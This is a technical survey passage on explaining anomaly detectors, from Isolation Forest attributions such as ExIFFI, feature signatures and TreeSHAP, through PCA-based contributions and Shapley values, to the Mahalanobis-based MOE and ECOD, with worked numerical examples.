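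When Arcudi and colleagues tested the more flexible forests on ten datasets, most of the average improvement in detection came from one artificial dataset. They trained the forests on normal rows only and compared their average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Over all ten datasets, the ordinary Isolation Forest averaged 0.68, the extended version 0.78, and the spherical and ellipsoidal versions 0.79. In the artificial dataset, the anomalies lie along a single axis, and the ordinary forest scored 0.06 while the others scored 1.00. Without that dataset, the averages for the ordinary, extended and ellipsoidal forests are 0.75, 0.76 and 0.76. The ordinary forest did best on one dataset of handwritten digits.

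The explanations were tested by removing features in order of importance and retesting detection. Explanation quality was similar for most split shapes but lower for neural-network splits, whose gradients vary erratically. A user with a working ordinary forest therefore has little reason to switch unless slanted structure in the data is hiding anomalies.

### How much each split shortens the path

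ExIFFI's weights measure isolation, but they have no exact relation to the anomaly score. *Feature signatures*, a method from astronomy, use the path lengths that determine the score. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) had already measured a feature's importance by how much it shortens the average path. Gangler, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies*, calculate the change in path length at every split.

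Before a split, the point shares its node with $n_k$ rows (counting itself), and the forest expects it to need $c(n_k)$ more splits, where $c$ is the average path length from the score formula. After the split, it has used one more split and expects to need $c(n_{k+1})$ more. The split therefore changes the expected path length by

$$\delta_k = 1 + c(n_{k+1}) - c(n_k).$$

A negative value means the split isolated the point faster than an average split would. The changes along a path add up exactly to the difference between the point's path length and $c(\psi)$, the average for the whole subsample. A feature's signature is the average of $\delta_k$ over all the splits on the point's paths that use that feature.

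In the earlier example where f1 removes six of 256 rows and f2 removes the other 249, the methods credit the two splits as follows:

| Method | Split on f1 | Split on f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local-DIFFI | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| ExIFFI | 1.02 | 250 |
| FuBIFFI | 1.02 | 125 |
| Feature signatures (negative means isolating) | +0.95 | −9.20 |

All the methods except Local-DIFFI identify f2 as the feature that isolated the point. Signatures also show that f1 was worse than average, which the other methods can't show because their values are never negative.

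For nodes with many rows, $\delta_k$ is close to $1 - 2\ln(n_k/n_{k+1})$. A signature is roughly an average of the logarithm of ExIFFI's weight, and a split helps if it leaves the point with less than about 61% of the rows. The logarithm matters when a feature's results vary between trees. Suppose one feature isolates a point from 249 others in one tree and removes almost nothing in another. Its ExIFFI importance is about 125 and its signature about −4.1. A second feature leaves the point with five of 250 rows in both trees, for an importance of 50 and a signature of −6.6. ExIFFI ranks the first feature higher, while signatures rank the second, more consistent one higher.

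Signatures are averages, so they don't add up to the path length, even though the individual changes do. Summing each feature's changes over all splits and dividing by the number of trees would give values that add up to it.

Gangler and colleagues applied signatures to 2,485 spectra of exploding stars. The 578 features of each spectrum were the brightness in 289 wavelength bands and the statistical uncertainty of each measurement. They used 3,000 trees, enough for each feature to appear about 26 times even if the average path has only five splits. The most anomalous spectrum looked noisy, but its signature showed that the forest had flagged it because of its uncertainty features rather than its brightness.

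Gangler and colleagues then grouped the most anomalous tenth of the spectra by signature. Four of the five groups had the signature of noise, so an astronomer looking for something new could examine 39 spectra instead of 232, provided those four groups contain nothing interesting. They do not report checking this. Still, grouping anomalies by explanation is a sensible way to set aside a common, boring kind.

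### Shapley values from the tree structure

The credit a signature gives each feature depends on the order in which the tree used the features. Shapley values average each feature's credit over all possible orders, and TreeSHAP can calculate them from a tree without running the model on every subset of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) developed TreeSHAP for supervised models such as random forests. Bergþórsdóttir tried it on an Isolation Forest in 2020 and knew of no earlier test.

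To find the expected output when only some features are known, TreeSHAP follows the row down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the row's own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows.

In an example tree grown from four rows, the first split, on f1, separates one row from the other three, which include the point being explained. The second split, on f2, isolates the point from the remaining two rows, which stay together because the tree has reached its depth limit. The point has a path length of 2, the row separated first has 1, and the remaining two rows each have 3, including the correction for sharing a leaf.

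| Known features | Expected path length |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.25 |
| f1 only | 2.67 |
| f2 only | ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 |
| Both | 2 |

Averaging over the two orders gives f1 a Shapley value of +0.33 and f2 a value of −0.58. They add up to −0.25, which is the point's path length of 2 minus the average of 2.25. Signatures assign +0.50 and −0.67 to the same splits.

TreeSHAP computes the same values in one pass, without going through every subset, by tracking how many subsets of each size would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. It suits Isolation Forests well because their trees have a depth of at most 8 with the usual subsample. The Shapley value for an average of models is the average of their Shapley values, so the values for a forest are the averages of the values for its trees.

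Lundberg and colleagues argue that averaging over feature orders is necessary. An older method by Saabas works much like signatures, crediting each split with the change in the model's expected output. In their example, a model predicts disease risk from fever and cough. When they change the model so that a cough raises the risk further, Saabas's method gives cough less credit than before. The same problem could affect signatures, but an Isolation Forest picks features in random order, so averaging over many trees should offset part of it.

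*Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) defines the output at each leaf as its depth plus the correction for leaves that hold more than one point. TreeSHAP therefore explains the path length, and a negative value means that the feature makes the point look more unusual. A user who reads the values as contributions to the anomaly score will get every sign wrong. The documentation of SHAP, the software package that includes TreeSHAP, warns that the explained output may differ from what the model's own prediction function returns.

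Reversing the signs of Shapley values for the mean path length doesn't give Shapley values for the anomaly score. The score is a curved function of the mean path length, so shortening the path by the same amount raises the score more when the path is already short. With three or more features, even the ranking of features by Shapley value can change. But ordering rows from shortest to longest mean path is the same as ordering them from highest to lowest score, so explaining the path length is a reasonable way to explain why one point ranks above another.

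The procedure above, called "tree path dependent" in SHAP's documentation, handles unknown features without background data. Lundberg and colleagues present it as an estimate of the conditional average, but it captures only part of the dependence between features. In the four-row tree, the weights at the first split are ¾ and ¼ whatever the value of f2, whereas a true conditional average would use f2 to judge which side the point was likely to be on.

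The package also offers an "interventional" option, which is the marginal approach. Its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. By default, the package uses this option whenever the user supplies background data, so two analysts with the same forest can get different explanations because one passed in a dataset. The difference may be large, as it was between the marginal and conditional averages for the two temperature probes.

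TreeSHAP is model-specific because it needs the splits, the thresholds and the number of training rows on each branch. Lundberg and colleagues present it as an alternative to model-agnostic methods, which they describe as slower and subject to sampling noise. People often call SHAP model-agnostic, which is true of KernelSHAP, so a comparison that names only "SHAP" leaves out whether the explainer had access to the trees. The software can be more restrictive than the algorithm. In an entry listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / david-cortes/isotree issues and pull requests*, a user of the isotree library reports an error message that TreeSHAP's explainer does not yet support the library's version of Isolation Forest.

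Shapley values still don't show whether features are unusual separately or only together. Visser and colleagues add interaction values, which measure how much two features contribute jointly beyond their separate effects. In the four-row tree, knowing f1 raises the expected path by 0.42 and knowing f2 lowers it by 0.50. If these effects simply added up, knowing both would change it by −0.08, but the actual change is −0.25, so the interaction is −0.17.

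They tested this on two artificial datasets. In one, either of two features was enough to recognise the anomalies. In the other, each value was ordinary and only the combination was unusual. DIFFI and SHAP gave almost the same importances in both cases. With the sign adjusted so that higher meant more important, the interaction was negative in the first dataset, where the features were redundant, and positive in the second. This helps a technician, because a correlation anomaly calls for comparing two readings rather than checking one.

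On the glass data, where barium and aluminium should identify headlamp glass, they measured how well each method ranked those two elements above the others. DIFFI had a ROC-AUC of 0.81, SHAP 0.84 and the version with interactions 0.96. The standard deviations for DIFFI and SHAP were 0.23 and 0.16, so the difference between their scores is too small to favour either. Visser and colleagues also found magnesium highly important for this glass. If they are right, scoring methods on barium and aluminium alone penalises a method for correctly ranking magnesium highly.

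### A graph of the whole forest

In *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest*, Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues (2025) combine all the trees in a forest into one graph to explain how the forest behaves in general. Averaging local explanations could also summarize the forest's behavior, but it hides the direction of the splits.

Each training row's path through each tree gives a list of the conditions it met, such as "f1 > 3.2" followed by "f4 ≤ 0.7". The list ends with the forest's classification of the row as an outlier or inlier. Ceschin and colleagues discard an outlier's list if it reaches the depth limit, since that tree didn't isolate the row early. They also drop the thresholds, because random thresholds almost never recur in different trees. The resulting graph has at most two nodes per feature, "f1 >" and "f1 ≤", plus one node for each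 class. An arrow between two nodes shows how often one condition directly follows the other, with extra weight for outliers to make up for their small number.

Each condition gets an Inlier-Outlier Propagation Score:

$$\text{IOP} = \frac{f_{\text{inlier}} - f_{\text{outlier}}}{f_{\text{in}}},$$

where the numerator compares how often the condition leads straight to each verdict and $f_{\text{in}}$ is the total weight of the arrows entering it. Negative scores mark conditions that isolate outliers. Only the last condition on a path leads to a verdict, so an earlier split that removed most of the other rows gets no direct credit.

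Ceschin and colleagues first tried the method on 200 artificial rows with one outlier, which they made by changing four of its six features. Three of the changes received the lowest scores, between −0.12 and −0.16, and the method identified their direction correctly. The fourth, a decrease in F3, scored +0.01 and looked neutral.

In a second dataset with four outliers, the three features altered in at least two outliers each had one condition with a negative score, while the three altered in only one outlier had none. A global summary mostly describes the common kinds of anomaly, so an engineer relying on it could easily miss a rare but serious fault.

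The clearest result came from thyroid measurements of 6,916 patients. High thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) had the lowest score, −0.24. High levels of the hormone T3 came next at −0.03, and all other conditions scored above zero. DIFFI could also rank TSH first, but it couldn't show that high rather than low values isolate patients.

However, the graph can't show how high a value must be to count as too high, because the method removes the thresholds. Ceschin and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not giving values and intervals, but theirs loses this information too. They present it as describing the feature boundaries of inliers and outliers, though it is better understood as a feature ranking with directions. They acknowledge that large forests require a lot of memory and that the method still needs a thorough comparison with SHAP and DIFFI.

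### Explanations after the data change

Each of these explanations describes one particular forest, but organisations retrain their detectors as their data change. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested whether ExIFFI's explanations remain faithful over time. Using card transactions with 376 features, Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60% (about 354,000 transactions) and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted significantly, but their relationship to fraud had not detectably changed.

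The forest used ordinary axis-parallel splits, so ExIFFI assigned each split's whole weight to one feature. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced a transaction's most important features with their medians from the training period, rescored the transaction and measured the relative change in its anomaly score. As a control, Ozechi also replaced the same number of randomly chosen features. The money-laundering trial lacked this control.

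Replacing the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. With 20 features, the ratio was 12.2. This is good evidence that ExIFFI finds features that affect the forest's score, but the random control is weak because many values in a transaction may already equal the median, and replacing those changes nothing. Choosing the random features only from those that differ from the median would make the test harder.

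The changes were also small in absolute terms. Replacing the top five features moved the original forest's score by 3.5% on average in the first window. Those five features held 18% of the total importance, which was spread over the equivalent of about 200 features, so a list of five shows an analyst only a small part of what produced the score.

By the fourth window, the effect of replacing the top five features had fallen from 3.5% to 3.2%, a relative decline of 9.1%. Ozechi attributes this to drift, but the retrained forests cast doubt on that explanation. Each was trained on one of the later windows, and their effects were also 3.5% to 10.7% weaker in the fourth window than in the first. Even the forest trained on the fourth window had its weakest effect there and its strongest in the first. If distance from the training data caused the decline, that forest should have shown the opposite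 pattern. More likely, the later transactions were harder to explain with five features.

Ozechi also checked whether the original forest's explanations still applied to newer forests. The paper is inconsistent about whether each newer forest was trained on a single window or on all the data up to that window. Replacing the features that the old explanation ranked highest had 72% to 77% of the effect on the new forest's score that replacing the new forest's own top features had, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features.

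The gap of roughly a quarter didn't grow from window to window, so drift may not be the main cause. Two Isolation Forests trained on identical data with different random seeds would also disagree about some features. The study didn't compare such a pair, so it can't separate the effect of new data from the effect of growing a new forest. Either way, a bank that keeps explanations on file should record which forest produced them and calculate new ones if it rescores the same transactions with a retrained forest.

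## Shapley values for detection by principal component analysis

Unlike an Isolation Forest's score, a PCA detector's reconstruction error is already a sum with one term per feature, so features can be ranked directly by their raw errors. This ranking can be misleading because a fault in one feature also raises the errors of others, as with the two temperature probes.

### How a fault spreads to other features

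PCA rebuilds every feature from the same few numbers, so one faulty reading changes the whole reconstruction. Subtracting the reconstruction from the row leaves a residual for each feature:

$$r = x - \hat x = Rx, \qquad R = I - W(W^{\mathsf T}W)^{-1}W^{\mathsf T}.$$

The raw error of feature $i$ is $r_i^2$. A fault that adds $f$ to feature $j$ changes $r_i$ by $R_{ij}f$, so it affects every feature $i$ with nonzero $R_{ij}$. Process engineers call this smearing. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) showed that smearing depends on how many directions the PCA keeps and tends to be worse between correlated features.

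Two small examples show how the raw errors can mislead. In both, every feature has a mean of 0 and PCA keeps one direction.

- **Three features, with loadings (1, 1, 2).** Features 1 and 2 are normally about equal, and feature 3 is about twice as large. PCA rebuilds the row (0, 0, 3) as (1, 1, 2), so each feature has an error of 1. The errors tie, even though features 1 and 2 agree with each other and only feature 3 is out of line.
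- **Two features, with loadings (1, 2).** PCA rebuilds the row (0, 3) as (1.2, 2.4), for errors of 1.44 and 0.36. Feature 1 looks four times as bad as feature 2.

In the two-feature example, the ratio of the two features' errors carries no information. This PCA discards only one direction, so the residuals are always a multiple of (2, −1), and feature 1 has four times the squared error of feature 2 in every row. Feature 1 therefore has the larger raw error even when feature 2 is the faulty one, however large the fault is.

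### Contribution plots and reconstruction-based contributions

Chemical engineers have used PCA to monitor plants since the 1990s. When the reconstruction error exceeds its limit, they often look at a contribution plot, a bar chart of the raw errors. In *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) demonstrated smearing with two temperatures and a pressure from an industrial process. They fitted a PCA to 45 normal production runs and then simulated a run in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The other temperature stayed exactly on target, but its residuals grew too.

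Westerhuis and colleagues proposed comparing each feature's error with a control limit based on its errors in normal runs. This corrects for features that PCA always rebuilds badly. If each feature in the two-feature example has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the errors average 0.08 and 0.02 in normal rows. The errors of 1.44 and 0.36 are then both 18 times their usual size, so the correction replaces a wrong ranking with a tie. In the three-feature example, the errors are 12, 12 and 30 times their usual size, which correctly singles out feature 3.

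In 2008, Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed measuring how much of the error would disappear if one feature could take any value. Lowering feature $i$ by $f$ changes the total error to $e - 2fr_i + f^2R_{ii}$. This is smallest at $f = r_i/R_{ii}$, and the reduction is the feature's reconstruction-based contribution:

$$\text{RBC}_i = \frac{r_i^2}{R_{ii}}.$$

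In the three-feature example, changing feature 3 from 3 to 0 removes the whole error of 3, while the best change to feature 1 or feature 2 removes only 1.2. When all features have equal noise, $R_{ii}$ is proportional to the average normal error, so this method ranks features in the same order as dividing each error by its control limit.

Alcala and Qin proved that if one sensor is faulty and all the others read their averages, no other sensor can have a larger contribution than the faulty one. This is because correcting the faulty sensor removes the entire error, and no other change can remove more. The result also holds approximately when the fault is so large that normal variation hardly matters. It does not hold for the raw errors, where another sensor can have a larger error than the faulty one.

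To test smaller faults, they simulated a process with six sensors and shifted one random sensor by up to 5 units in each of 2,000 trials. Among the faults that the reconstruction error detected, the raw errors ranked the faulty sensor first 78.3% of the time, and the reconstruction-based contributions did so 90.9% of the time. When the score also included how far the row lay from the average along the directions PCA keeps, the rates for the same faults rose to 95.3% and 97.9%. Much of the useful evidence evidently lies in those directions, which the reconstruction error ignores.

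### Where these remedies fail

The guarantee allows ties. Ji, He and Zhou (2016), in *On the use of reconstruction-based contribution for fault diagnosis*, point out that the method is useless when PCA discards only one direction. The two-feature example is such a case. Either raising feature 1 to 1.5 or lowering feature 2 to 0 would remove the whole error, so both features get 1.8.

The guarantee also covers only one faulty sensor. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated two equal faults at once and found that raw errors identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. Reconstruction-based contributions did better, and ranking the sensors by how far each was from its own average did better still. That ranking did worse than reconstruction-based contributions only for small faults in a single sensor.

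Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, reached a similar conclusion. They altered one to three features at a time in simulated data, a simulated yeast process and network traffic. Squaring each feature's deviation from its average usually separated the altered features at least as well as the PCA-based methods did. The main exception was the reconstruction error on data with about as many rows as features. However, they created the anomalies by pushing values away from the average, which favours a method that measures that distance. It would not help with a correlation anomaly. Still, any more elaborate explainer should have to beat this baseline.

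### Takeishi's value function

Takeishi uses Shapley values to divide the reconstruction error among the features, which requires the expected error when only some features are known. Takeishi decided against training a new PCA on each subset of features because that would mean fitting and storing many models, and because it is unclear how many directions a PCA of two or three features should keep.

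The alternative is to keep the original PCA and average over the unknown features. A PCA detector is useful because features depend on each other, so Takeishi averages over the unknown features conditional on the known ones, whereas many explainers treat the features as independent. The conditional average is usually hard to compute, but it has an exact solution for a PCA detector.

The solution comes from probabilistic PCA, which treats each row as

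$$x = Wz + \text{noise},$$

where $z$ holds a few independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. Rows are then Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $C = WW^{\mathsf T} + \sigma^2 I$. If $S$ is the set of known features and $U$ the set of unknown ones, the unknown values are also Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$m = C_{US}C_S^{-1}x_S, \qquad V = C_U - C_{US}C_S^{-1}C_{SU}.$$

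The subscripts select rows and columns of $C$, so $C_{US}$ holds the covariances between unknown and known features. The mean $m$ is the best prediction of the unknown readings, and $V$ describes how much the actual readings are likely to differ from it.

The reconstruction error is a quadratic function of the row, so its average depends only on $m$ and $V$. Let $x^{(S)}$ be the row with its known readings in place and $m$ filled in for the rest. The value function is

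$$v(S) = \frac1d\Bigl[e\bigl(x^{(S)}\bigr) + \operatorname{tr}(R_U V)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the error of the filled-in row. The second is the extra error expected because the unknown readings vary around their predictions. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Takeishi divides by the number of features $d$, which changes the scale but not the ranking.

### What is exact and what is sampled

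Once PCA has fitted $W$ and $\sigma^2$, the formula gives $v(S)$ exactly under the Gaussian model, without background data or simulated rows. But Shapley values are averages over all orders of the features, and with many features there are too many orders to go through.

Takeishi estimates this average by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Compute $v$ for the features that come before feature $i$, and again with feature $i$ added.
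3. Record the difference.
4. Repeat for many orders and average the differences.

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. For feature 3 in the three-feature example, 100 orders would give a standard error of about 0.04 on a value of 0.51. The procedure also draws separate orders for each feature, so the estimates add up to the right total only approximately. Using the same orders for every feature would fix this, because the changes along each order add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$.

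Sampling isn't always necessary. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, so a computer can evaluate all of them and obtain exact Shapley values.

### The two examples again

The expected errors below are for the row (0, 0, 3) in the three-feature example, with a noise variance of 0.1. They include the division by three.

| Known features | Expected error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.067 |
| 1 only, or 2 only | 0.064 |
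| 3 only | 0.067 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.032 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.633 |
| All three | 1 |

A reading of 3 on feature 3 is not suspicious by itself, because the model predicts readings of about 1.46 for the other two features. Features 1 and 2 together make the row look more ordinary than average because their readings are consistent with each other. The expected error rises sharply only when feature 3 is combined with a feature whose reading is inconsistent with it.

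Feature 3 adds almost nothing if it comes first, 0.569 if it comes second and 0.968 if it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is the average of these amounts, 0.512. Features 1 and 2 get 0.210 each. The three values add up to 0.933, which is the actual error (1) minus the error expected when no feature is known (0.067).

Feature 3 now ranks first, whereas the raw errors were tied. But some smearing remains, because features 1 and 2 together still account for 45% of the total. In some orders they come after feature 3, when the model has already adjusted its predictions to fit the faulty reading, so they seem to be the faulty ones.

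In the two-feature example, the expected error is 0.05 when neither feature is known, 0.046 with only feature 1, 0.050 with only feature 2 and 0.9 with both. Adding the second feature raises the error by about 0.85, whichever feature it is, so the Shapley values are almost equal, at 0.423 and 0.427. They are a better answer than the raw errors because, as with the temperature probes, we can't tell from two conflicting readings which one is at fault.

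A user who always investigates the top-ranked feature would miss that, since 0.427 is larger than 0.423. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) found that Shapley values can perform very badly at picking out one faulty sensor in some two-sensor cases with dependent readings.

### Tests on altered cars

Takeishi tested the method on specifications of cars and trucks released in 2004, with 11 features such as price, weight and engine size. After removing vehicles with missing values, Takeishi trained a PCA with eight directions on 300 vehicles and kept 87 for testing. Each trial replaced one feature of one test vehicle with the highest value of that feature in the test set. Covering every feature of every test vehicle took 957 trials. A variant used the lowest value instead.

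| Altered value | Explanation | Altered feature ranked first | Altered feature in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Raw errors | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Maximum | Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Minimum | Raw errors | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Minimum | Shapley values | 48.4% | 71.0% |

Random ranking would put the altered feature first 9% of the time and in the top three 27% of the time. Shapley values clearly improve on raw errors. In one trial that Takeishi shows, the altered feature was a vehicle's weight, but the largest raw error was on engine size. Even so, the top-ranked feature was wrong in more than half of the trials, so a technician would do better to check the top three.

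Some of those failures were unavoidable, because a vehicle that already had the highest value didn't change at all, and one close to it barely changed. The rates appear to cover all 957 trials, including those in which the altered vehicle would not have raised an alert.

A more serious problem is that the test compared Shapley values with too few other methods. The altered value was always the most extreme one in the test set, so ranking features by their distance from average might have worked well too. The test also left out reconstruction-based contributions, which had been available for over a decade and take far less computation. It therefore shows only that Shapley values beat the weakest of the older explanations.

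### Agreement with raw errors on ten datasets

Takeishi also compared Shapley values with raw errors on ten public datasets where PCA detected anomalies well. The features responsible for these anomalies were unknown, so the comparison measured only how closely the two explanations agreed. For each feature, Takeishi calculated the correlation between its raw error and its Shapley value across the test rows. The table gives the median correlation over features.

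| Dataset | Features | All test rows | Normal rows | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio | 21 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.797 |
| ForestCover | 10 | 0.756 | 0.536 | 0.808 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.854 | 0.268 | 0.854 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Satimage-2 | 36 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.981 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.869 | 0.958 | 0.893 |
| Vowels | 12 | 0.883 | 0.833 | 0.877 |
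| WBC | 30 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.657 |

For anomalies, the correlation exceeded 0.9 on four datasets, all with at least 30 features, and was lowest on Wine. Takeishi concludes that the results don't rule out using raw errors, although the two explanations sometimes disagree.

A high correlation shows that a feature's Shapley value rises from row to row when its raw error does. This is limited evidence for using raw errors as explanations, because a user needs to know which feature ranks first within one row. In the two-feature example, the two explanations are almost perfectly correlated across anomalies, yet the raw errors always put feature 1 far ahead, while the Shapley values of the two features are nearly equal.

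### Assumptions and negative values

The formula for the exact value function assumes that normal rows follow a Gaussian distribution with the same noise variance in every feature, and PCA can describe only linear relations between features. Data with several operating modes, such as readings from a machine that runs at two speeds, would break these assumptions. The predictions for unknown readings could then fall between the modes, where no real row lies. Takeishi suggests mixtures of PCAs for such data.

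Assuming that the data are centred on zero is only a convenience, since anyone can subtract the training averages first. Scaling matters more, because if one feature is in pascals and another in bars, the feature in pascals will dominate the reconstruction error and its explanation. The training data should also contain few or no anomalies, because the model learns from these data which correlations are normal.

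Autoencoders, neural networks that compress and rebuild rows, also produce a reconstruction error, but the method doesn't carry over to them directly because they have no simple formula for the conditional distribution.

Unlike raw errors, Shapley values can be negative, and Takeishi acknowledges that negative ones are hard to interpret. A negative value means that learning the feature's reading lowered the expected error on average, making the row look more ordinary. Even a perfectly normal row has some negative values. In the three-feature example, a row of three zeros has no reconstruction error, so its Shapley values must add up to −0.067.

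Takeishi also notes that Shapley values usually spread over many features instead of concentrating on a few. The three-feature example shows this on a small scale.

### Shapley values for the Mahalanobis distance

A related detector allows a much faster calculation. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row lies from the mean $\mu$, taking the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into account:

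$$\text{MD}^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Omega\,(x-\mu), \qquad \Omega = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum, over all principal directions, of the row's squared coordinate divided by the variance in that direction. The reconstruction error uses only the directions that PCA discards. In the three-feature example, the row (4, 4, 8) fits the usual pattern and has no reconstruction error. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 15.7, well above the common cutoff of 9.35 for three features, because the row is far from the mean.

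Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, fill in unknown features with their means. If $u_j = x_j - \mu_j$ is the deviation of feature $j$ from its mean, adding feature $k$ to a set $S$ of known features changes the squared distance by

$$u_k\Bigl(\omega_{kk}u_k + 2\sum_{j\in S}\omega_{jk}u_j\Bigr),$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of $\Omega$. Any other feature $j$ comes before feature $k$ in exactly half of all orders. Averaging over the orders therefore cancels the 2, which leaves

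$$\varphi_k = u_k\sum_{j=1}^{d}\omega_{jk}u_j.$$

This Shapley value is exact, and computing it takes a single sum over the features, without enumerating subsets or sampling. The sum is already an intermediate step in computing the distance, so the explanation needs almost no extra computation.

The Shapley values simplify because the mean stands in for absent features and the score is quadratic. The same argument gives $x_k r_k$ for the reconstruction error when the data are centred. Process engineers already had this formula as one of several types of contribution, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues call it the partial decomposition.

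The drawback of the shortcut is that a feature at its mean always gets an attribution of exactly 0, even if the mean is the wrong value for it. All the methods can be used to explain the two example rows, with the covariance matrix from probabilistic PCA used for the Mahalanobis distance. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row of the table are meaningful.

| Method | Row (0, 0, 3) | Row (0, 3) |
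|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 1, 1, 1 | 1.44, 0.36 |
| Reconstruction-based contributions | 1.2, 1.2, 3 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Takeishi's Shapley values | 0.21, 0.21, 0.51 | 0.423, 0.427 |
| Mahalanobis Shapley values | 0, 0, 31.0 | 0, 19.4 |

The Mahalanobis values give the clearest answer for the row (0, 0, 3), but they are just as definite for (0, 3), where the evidence doesn't justify it. If feature 1 got stuck at 0 when it should have read 1.5, the values assign all the credit to the healthy sensor.

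Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a more striking example with five features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. For the row (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5), the Shapley values are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84. The three features with values close to 2.2 get the most, and the feature at 0 gets nothing, even though it is the obvious oddity next to those three.

### Comparing each feature with what the others predict

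To handle such cases, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser developed the Multivariate Outlier Explainer (MOE). It replaces the mean with a reference point based on the row itself. At first, the reference for each feature is the value predicted from all the other features. MOE computes Shapley values relative to this point, moves the feature with the highest value a small step towards its reference, and repeats until the row no longer counts as an outlier. As it identifies suspicious features, it stops using them to predict the others.

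In the five-feature example, MOE flags the first two features. The expected value of the first is now about 2.2 instead of 0, and its Shapley value is about 35, while no other feature's is more than about 7. These Shapley values add up to the squared distance from the new reference point, so their sum is no longer the detector's original score.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser compared MOE with a similar procedure that moves features towards their means. In one simulation, the altered values broke the usual correlations but were fairly ordinary individually. When the correlations ranged from weak to strong, 92% of the values that MOE flagged were truly altered, against 55% for the mean-based procedure. Both procedures found about 55% of the altered values. With low correlations, the mean-based procedure had the higher F1 (0.73 against 0.70), which makes sense because the other features are then of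 little use for predicting what a reading should be.

A dataset of cars from the television programme *Top Gear* shows the practical difference. The Bugatti Veyron and the Pagani Huayra are both outliers mainly because of their price. MOE also gives a high value to the Pagani's weight of 1,350 kg, which is unexpectedly low for such an expensive sports car, but not to the Bugatti's 1,990 kg. The top feature for the Ssangyong Rodius was an acceleration time of 0, which was an error in the data.

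All these results depend on a good estimate of the covariance matrix. Outliers in the training data can distort this estimate so much that they go undetected, so Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use a robust estimator based on the most consistent part of the data. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several curves measured over time. The explanation shows which curve was unusual and when, and the computation still grows only linearly with the number of components.

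## Detectors whose scores already separate by feature

The squared Mahalanobis distance breaks down by feature because its last step is a sum over features. Several other detectors also have built-in explanations. The simplest is ECOD, which handles each feature separately.

### ECOD: a sum of tail probabilities

ECOD's score for a row depends on how many training rows have values at least as extreme. For feature $j$, let $L_j$ be the share of rows whose value is the same or lower, and $R_j$ the share whose value is the same or higher. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, add up the logarithms of these shares in three ways and keep the largest result:

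$$\text{score} = \max\Bigl\{-\sum_j \ln L_j,\ \ -\sum_j \ln R_j,\ \ -\sum_j \ln T_j\Bigr\}.$$

The first sum is large for rows with low values and the second for rows with high values. The third uses each feature's longer tail, so $T_j$ is $L_j$ if the feature has negative skewness and $R_j$ otherwise.

Suppose a ventilation unit has three features and 1,000 training rows, and one row has these shares:

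| Feature | Same or lower | Same or higher | Skewness | $-\ln L_j$ | $-\ln R_j$ | $-\ln T_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airflow | 0.996 | 0.005 | Positive | 0.00 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Temperature | 0.010 | 0.991 | Negative | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Valve position | 0.591 | 0.410 | Positive | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sum | | | | 5.14 | 6.20 | 10.80 |

The score is 10.80, and the terms in the last column are the explanation. Airflow and temperature account for most of the score, and the technician can also see that airflow was high and temperature low.

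The choice of tails can hide a feature. If temperature had positive skewness, the third sum would equal the second, and temperature would contribute 0.01 even though only 1% of rows are as cold. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to try every combination of tails when there are many features, but the largest of those sums is easy to find by taking the larger term for each feature. This would also raise the scores of values in the short tail of a skewed distribution, such as very small payments, which are often harmless.

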